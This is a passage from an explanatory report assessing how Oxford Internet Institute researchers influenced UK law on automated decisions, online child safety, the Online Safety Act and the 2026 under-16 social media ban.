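Wachter told MPs on 14 November that Lords amendments would close one of the GDPR's loopholes. She said people would learn when the law had allowed an automated decision about them, and could then ask for a new decision. But this safeguard was in the government's own Bill and closely followed a section of the Data Protection Act 1998, which predates the OII.

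### The Lords AI committee

The Lords AI committee heard Wachter together with Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, and the media scholar Mercedes Bunz, according to UK Parliament's *AI oral evidence volume*. In its April 2018 report, the committee proposed five principles for AI, including that it should be intelligible and fair. The committee also took a harder line than Wachter had, saying that organisations shouldn't use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. That might mean waiting to use some neural networks until better methods exist. Wachter and her co-authors had designed counterfactuals for such systems.

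Two years later, in a February 2020 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020), a peer cited the committee's evidence to argue that Article 22 protects too few people, because few highly significant decisions are fully automated. Wachter had made the same point to MPs. But the peer also said that Article 22 "contains a right to explanation provision", which contradicts the OII paper's best-known claim, that it contains no such right.

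### The Information Commissioner's guidance

Oxford also says that Wachter's work on counterfactual explanations "heavily influenced" the Information Commissioner's guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The Commissioner's office published the guidance with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It isn't legally binding, but it sets out how the regulator thinks organisations should explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected.

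The guidance covers counterfactual explanations only in an annex, as one of many technical methods. It is organised mainly around six kinds of explanation, which deal with the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and the system's wider impact. Counterfactuals help mainly with the first. A rejected applicant can't use a counterfactual to find out who is responsible for the system, for example, or whether it treats different groups fairly. The work clearly had some effect on the guidance, but "heavily influenced" is too strong. It could easily have reached the guidance through the Turing Institute, where Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell were all fellows in 2017.

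The guidance may change. The Commissioner's office put it under review after Parliament changed the law on automated decisions in 2025.

### Later inquiries

Wachter gave evidence to Parliament again in February 2021. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) lists her as a witness on freedom of expression online. She appeared with another Oxford academic, the philosopher Carissa Véliz. Committees can easily find researchers who have already given evidence, so a long list of appearances is partly a result of the first one.

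Researchers can also use claims of past influence as credentials. In *Written evidence*, Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2023) introduced themselves partly by saying that research by Luc Rocher, a lecturer at the OII, on the limits of anonymisation had "led to changes to the UK's Data Protection Bill". The sentence doesn't identify a clause, amendment or date, so a committee would have had to take the claim on trust.

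Mariarosaria Taddeo, who works on the ethics of defence technology at the OII, gave evidence to a 2023 House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems. She and a colleague had criticised the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous weapon for setting too high a threshold. A rule against such weapons would have no effect if no real weapon met the definition. In December 2023 the committee recommended that the government adopt a working definition, but the government declined.

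The recommendation is consistent with Taddeo's criticism, but in 2018 the Lords AI committee had already asked the government to change its definition. The complaint was familiar by 2023, so the new committee could easily have reached the same view without her.

### The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law. It lets organisations make significant decisions by software alone in many more cases than Article 22's three exceptions allowed, if they provide certain safeguards. It keeps tighter limits for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

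Supporters and critics of the Bill agreed that it would loosen existing rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Data Use and Access Bill Automated decision making in the spotlight* described it as relaxing the existing restrictions, and the Open Rights Group's *BRIEFING Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025) said it would remove important protections.

On one point, the Act does what Lord Clement-Jones asked for in 2017. It defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, the kind of definition that the minister had called unnecessary. But ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, a power that the Conservative peer Lord Holmes highlighted while the Bill was in Parliament. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, wanted the law itself to require a reviewer with the competence, training and authority to change the decision. Without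 that requirement, a future government could set a low standard.

| | Wachter's evidence, 2017 | Commons committee, 2018 | The 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a decision | People need them to contest it | Regulators should consider a right to explanation | Information about the decision, but no express right to reasons |
| Partly automated decisions | Cover "predominantly" automated ones | A "grey area" | Covered only if human involvement isn't meaningful |
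| Telling people about automated decisions | Welcomed a duty for decisions authorised by law | Regretted that the duty went no further | Covers all significant automated decisions |
| Audits and certificates | Could build trust | The new Centre should assess them | Not among the safeguards |

The change in the third row is an improvement, but the same law permits many more automated decisions. The first row matters most for the OII's argument, because people can still contest a decision but the Act doesn't expressly entitle them to the reasons they would need to contest it well. Wachter and colleagues had identified the same weakness in the GDPR eight years earlier.

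In Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, a parliamentarian describes proposing a right to a personalised explanation of any automated decision. The explanation would either say which parts of a person's data had probably influenced the result or give a counterfactual, which is the OII's own method. This is the closest that the method has come to being written into a UK statute, but the final Act doesn't include it.

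British courts may still have to decide whether people can get an explanation by another legal route. UK law kept the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and in February 2025 the EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase as requiring a real explanation. British courts can consider that ruling but don't have to follow it, so they could still adopt the OII's narrower reading, which was not adopted in the EU.

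## Child protection online and the Online Safety Act

In early 2015 the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) asked seven academics how children come across pornography online and what future governments should consider if they wanted to limit this exposure. Victoria Nash of the OII led the panel and compiled its report, *Identifying the routes by which children view pornography online* (Nash, Adler and colleagues, 2015). Joss Wright, also of the OII, was another member.

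### The expert panel

The panel reviewed existing research and did none of its own. Each member answered DCMS's questions in writing, and the panel met on 2 March 2015 to discuss them. They had little time, no lawyer and patchy data. Researchers can't show pornography to children in experiments, so most studies could find only that viewing it was correlated with certain attitudes or behaviour, not that it caused them. DCMS had also started from the assumption that pornography harms children, and Nash and colleagues wrote that they were "not expected to challenge this".

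In a 2013 survey that the panel relied on, 17% of UK children aged 9 to 16 had seen sexual images in the past year, online or offline. The figure was 2% at ages 9 to 10 and 25% at ages 13 to 16. Social networks were the most common source, reported by 7% of all the children, followed by television and films at 6%. The panel concluded that pornographic websites weren't the main route. But the survey covered images of naked people as well as pornography, so it probably exaggerates the importance of television. Web-tracking data suggested that about 6% of 6- to 15-year-olds had visited an adult site in a single month.

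Nash and colleagues cautiously favoured age checks. They thought UK pornography companies should check ages at least as strictly as licensed gambling sites did, while protecting users' privacy. They warned that children could borrow a parent's card, and that under-18s' ages were much harder to check because no public database covers minors. No panel member could think of a policy that would greatly reduce children's viewing of online pornography. Filters might stop a child from stumbling on it but would do little to stop a determined teenager, and stricter blocking could push teenagers towards routes that parents find harder to see. *New measures needed to help protect children from online pornography*, published by one panel member's university, LSHTM, includes a comment that deliberate access is "near-impossible to prevent".

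DCMS published the report in February 2016 alongside its consultation, *Child Safety Online* (DCMS, 2016). In the consultation, DCMS cited the panel on the many routes to pornography and noted that the panel's definition was very similar to its own. But it proposed age checks for commercial pornography sites, which the panel had said were not the main route.

The policy came from the Conservative Party's 2015 manifesto. DCMS's *Child safety online* (2016) records that the party had promised age verification for "all sites containing pornographic material". The panel met about six weeks before the manifesto appeared, so its members could in principle have influenced the pledge, but they submitted their report seven months after it. DCMS described the report as "helpful context" on its consultation page, also called *Child Safety Online*, and that description seems accurate.

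DCMS also used some of the same evidence less carefully than the panel. Its list of headline figures included a study in which adolescents who viewed violent pornography were six times as likely to report sexually aggressive behaviour. The panel had cited that study too, but DCMS's list left out the panel's caveat that nobody could tell whether the viewing or the aggression came first. The ministers' foreword was closer to the panel's view, accepting that determined teenagers would always find a way to view pornography.

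### Age checks that never started

The government put age checks into the Digital Economy Bill in July 2016, as the anti-censorship site Melon Farmers reported. The resulting Digital Economy Act 2017 required commercial pornography sites to check that users were adults, and ministers chose the British Board of Film Classification as the regulator. Later regulations exempted free sites if pornography made up less than a third of their content. This exempted social networks such as Twitter, although Nash's panel had suggested talking to Twitter and Tumblr about age checks.

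The first law to require the age checks that the panel had wanted for pornography companies never took effect. Ministers postponed the start several times. In June 2019 they admitted that they had failed to notify the European Commission of the rules, which EU law required. In October they dropped the scheme, saying they would pursue its aims through a broader law on online harms.

In the meantime, Nash and Przybylski had tested one of the alternatives, household internet filters. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018) used surveys of young people in Europe to estimate that between 17 and 77 households would have to use filters to keep one young person from seeing sexual content. The estimate made filters look much less promising than they had three years earlier, when Nash's panel suggested that the government consider requiring internet providers to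 offer them free to households.

### Where the duty of care came from

The Online Safety Act began with the idea that online platforms owe their users a duty of care. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant, developed the idea from 2018 at the Carnegie UK Trust, a charity. They compared platforms to employers and landowners, who must take reasonable care to keep people safe on their premises. Platforms would have to identify and reduce foreseeable harms under a regulator's supervision.

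The charity Carnegie UK Trust says in *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021) that the Lords Communications Committee and the Commons Science and Technology Committee both endorsed its model. The UK Government then proposed a statutory duty of care in its *Online Harms White Paper* in April 2019. Carnegie has an interest in claiming the credit, but the dates are consistent with its account. In a paper also titled *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), Woods, Perrin and their colleague Maeve Walsh welcomed the proposal as a significant step.

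Nash's panel had used the phrase "duty of care" in 2015 to mean the duty that governments owe to children under the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. The panel considered new legal duties for some companies, such as internet providers, but it didn't propose the Act's central idea, a general duty on platforms to assess and reduce risk. That idea therefore came from outside the OII.

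### What the Act requires

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023. The phrase "duties of care" survives in a heading, but the Act replaces the single general duty with a long list of specific ones. A service that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them and take proportionate steps to reduce those risks. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) explains how the main duties vary with the content:

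- **Pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.** Services that allow such content must use "highly effective" age assurance to keep it from anyone under 18.
- **Bullying, hateful abuse, violent content and dangerous challenges.** Services must protect children in the age groups at risk.
- **Pornography that a site publishes itself.** The site must check users' ages before showing them any.

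The rules for pornography publishers took effect in January 2025 and the wider child protection duties in July 2025. Ofcom judges age checks by their accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness, and doesn't accept users simply stating their age. As passed in 2023, the Act set no minimum age for social media.

| Nash's panel, 2015 | Later law |
|---|---|
| UK pornography companies should check ages as strictly as gambling sites | Required, and foreign sites with UK users must do so too |
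| Discuss age checks with social networks that allow adult content | Required if a service allows pornography |
| Consider making internet providers offer free filters | Not in the Act |
| Consider compulsory sex and relationships education | Compulsory in England's secondary schools since 2020, under another law |
| Stop children downloading adult-rated apps | No specific duty on app stores to check ages; Ofcom will report on them by January 2027 |

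The law matches the panel's report most closely on age checks. But children's charities and many MPs had campaigned for the same checks, and the government had promised them before it received the report. On sex education, the panel supported a call the Commons Education Committee had already made.

In *Treating the symptoms or the disease?* (Nash and Felton, 2024), Nash and Lisa Felton criticised the Act for concentrating too much on content. They wrote that people had expected a law about platforms' systems, which would cover how a service recommends videos, for example, as well as which videos it removes. They concluded that the Act regulates design only in part, and that its focus on controlling content may make it less effective as services change. They also doubted that it ensured proportionality and accountability.

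The article came out after the Act had passed, so it could influence only how the government applied or amended the law. The law lecturer Beatriz Kira made a complaint similar to the article's in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Online Safety Act* (2025), telling peers that recommender systems often amplify content that is "awful but, often, lawful". Such content had dropped out of the Bill's scope during its passage, which she said left Ofcom with little power over how platforms spread it.

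### Przybylski and the evidence on screen time

Przybylski has also studied whether spending time online makes children unhappy. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), he and Amy Orben, then also at Oxford, analysed three British and American surveys covering more than 350,000 adolescents. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of reasonable ways, for example by choosing different questions to measure well-being, and may report only the analysis with the most striking result. Orben and Przybylski ran a very large number of these analyses and reported the full range of results.

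Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that adolescents who used more technology had slightly lower well-being. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.06. The association with well-being was nearly as negative for regularly eating potatoes, and more negative for wearing glasses.

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, with colleagues, replied in *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020). They argued that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys, which hid a stronger association among girls who use social media heavily. They added that a factor can explain very little of the overall variation and still matter for public health. In several surveys, heavy users were about twice as likely as light users to have low well-being.

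The critics are right that an average over all adolescents is a poor measure of the effect on those worst affected. But their own comparison doesn't show that social media caused the difference, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

Przybylski's own later work gives some support to concern about particular ages. *Windows of Developmental Sensitivity to Social Media* (2022), which he wrote with Orben and others, found that heavier use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. It found the same association for both sexes at 19, an age that no proposed ban would cover.

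The Commons Science and Technology Committee published a report on social media and young people's health on 31 January 2019, about two weeks after the first of these papers. It agreed that the research was too limited to settle the question and wanted companies to share data with researchers, as Przybylski has long wanted. The paper probably had little influence on the report, given the timing, and the UK's chief medical officers reached a similar view of the evidence a week after the report. The committee recommended a statutory duty of care despite the uncertainty about the average effect.

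Przybylski's side has had more success on data access. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make rules requiring online services to give researchers information about online safety. Many other academics and campaigners had also asked for this.

### What Ofcom found

Ofcom's first report on age assurance, from July 2026, found that users completed more than 69 million age checks across 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. All of the UK's ten most popular pornography sites now check ages, and Ofcom found that the checks appear to deter many children who try to visit them.

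However, almost half of the pornography services that children visit have no checks, and some of those sites have become more popular. Nash's panel warned about this kind of displacement in 2015. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 5% of children said they had got around the checks and 16% thought they could. A quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, in the previous six months. Children may use VPNs for other reasons, and they may not want to tell a researcher that they have broken a rule.

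On social media the checks are weaker. Some platforms let people state their own age, then use software to infer from their behaviour whether they are children. *Online Safety* (Miah and Littlewood, 2026) reports that the companies defend this as a way to collect less personal data. But a child has to use the service for a while before the software can make that inference. Ofcom's summary, *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026*, ruled out the method for enforcing a minimum age and said that social media companies had failed to enforce their existing minimum ages.

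More checks haven't yet reduced harm by much. Ofcom's first statutory review of harmful content, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), published in October, found no significant change in the share of children who encountered such content during the first nine months of the new duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). Nine months is a short time, and the figure covers much more than pornography. But Miah and Littlewood write that Ofcom has suggested one reason may be that recommender systems still show children harmful posts. If so, this supports Nash and Felton's concern that the law leaves so much of platforms' design alone.

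### The ban for under-16s

Australia began barring under-16s from major social media services on 10 December 2025. Six weeks later, with British ministers considering the same step, Nash (2026) argued in *Is an under-16 social media ban the right course?* that a ban wouldn't solve the wider problems. Platforms had closed 4.7 million accounts in Australia, but some children had moved to smaller apps or VPNs. She worried that children would end up on less well-regulated services and have fewer chances to learn to handle risks themselves.

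Nash didn't deny that some children come to serious harm online, but she wrote that large studies suggest fears about mental health are overstated, and that not using social media is also associated with negative outcomes. Przybylski reads the evidence in a similar way. Nash took the popularity of Australia's ban among parents as a sign that they didn't trust companies to look after their children, and she wanted policy to address that distrust directly.

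The UK government consulted the public from March to May 2026, according to DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026), and received more than 116,000 responses. Nine in ten parents supported a social media ban for under-16s, and two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s shouldn't be allowed on at least some platforms. People who answer a consultation aren't necessarily typical, but the result left little doubt that a ban had political support. On 15 June the government announced a ban modelled on Australia's in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (DSIT, 2026). Parliament had already given ministers the power to set age limits by amending the Online Safety Act.

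The ban makes age checks harder because, as Nash's panel said in 2015, it is easier to show that someone is an adult than to prove a teenager's exact age. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) on 29 October. According to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), the assessment accepted four methods, down from seven at age 18: photo ID matching, digital identity services, checks based on banking information and facial age estimation. VPNLab.io, which compares VPN services, also reports that about 150,000 people aged 16 or 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence.

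Some adults will also have to prove their age, though it isn't clear how many. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK social media ban* that many will, while DCMS says that many won't, for instance because their account is more than 16 years old. Nash had pointed out in January that age checks were becoming normal for every internet user, and that this had drawn far less attention than the bans.

In December 2026, under a new prime minister, the government set 26 May 2027 as the date from which under-16s will lose access to social media accounts, according to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026). The government expects the ban to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Discord and others, but not messaging apps or educational services. It also plans further rules by May on livestreaming and contact with strangers, and default overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds.

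Ministers rejected Nash's main advice about the ban, but parts of the new policy resemble what she and Felton had wanted. The ban applies to platforms with features such as infinite feeds, and the curfews and limits on contact with strangers change how services work, regardless of content. The resemblance is weak evidence of OII influence, because Woods, Perrin and several children's charities had argued for regulating design long before 2024. Nash and Felton also wanted the law to make platforms safer to use, whereas the ban mostly uses design to decide which services children must leave.

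Nash and Przybylski both doubt that social media harms the average child as much as people claim in public debate. Nash's panel accepted that governments might have to act before the evidence was certain, as long as the measures worked and did little unintended harm. Przybylski's studies measure the average association between technology use and well-being, which could be close to zero even if a minority of children were being bullied or groomed. A minister could accept all of his figures and still support the Online Safety Act, but would find it harder to use them to justify a ban on mental health grounds.
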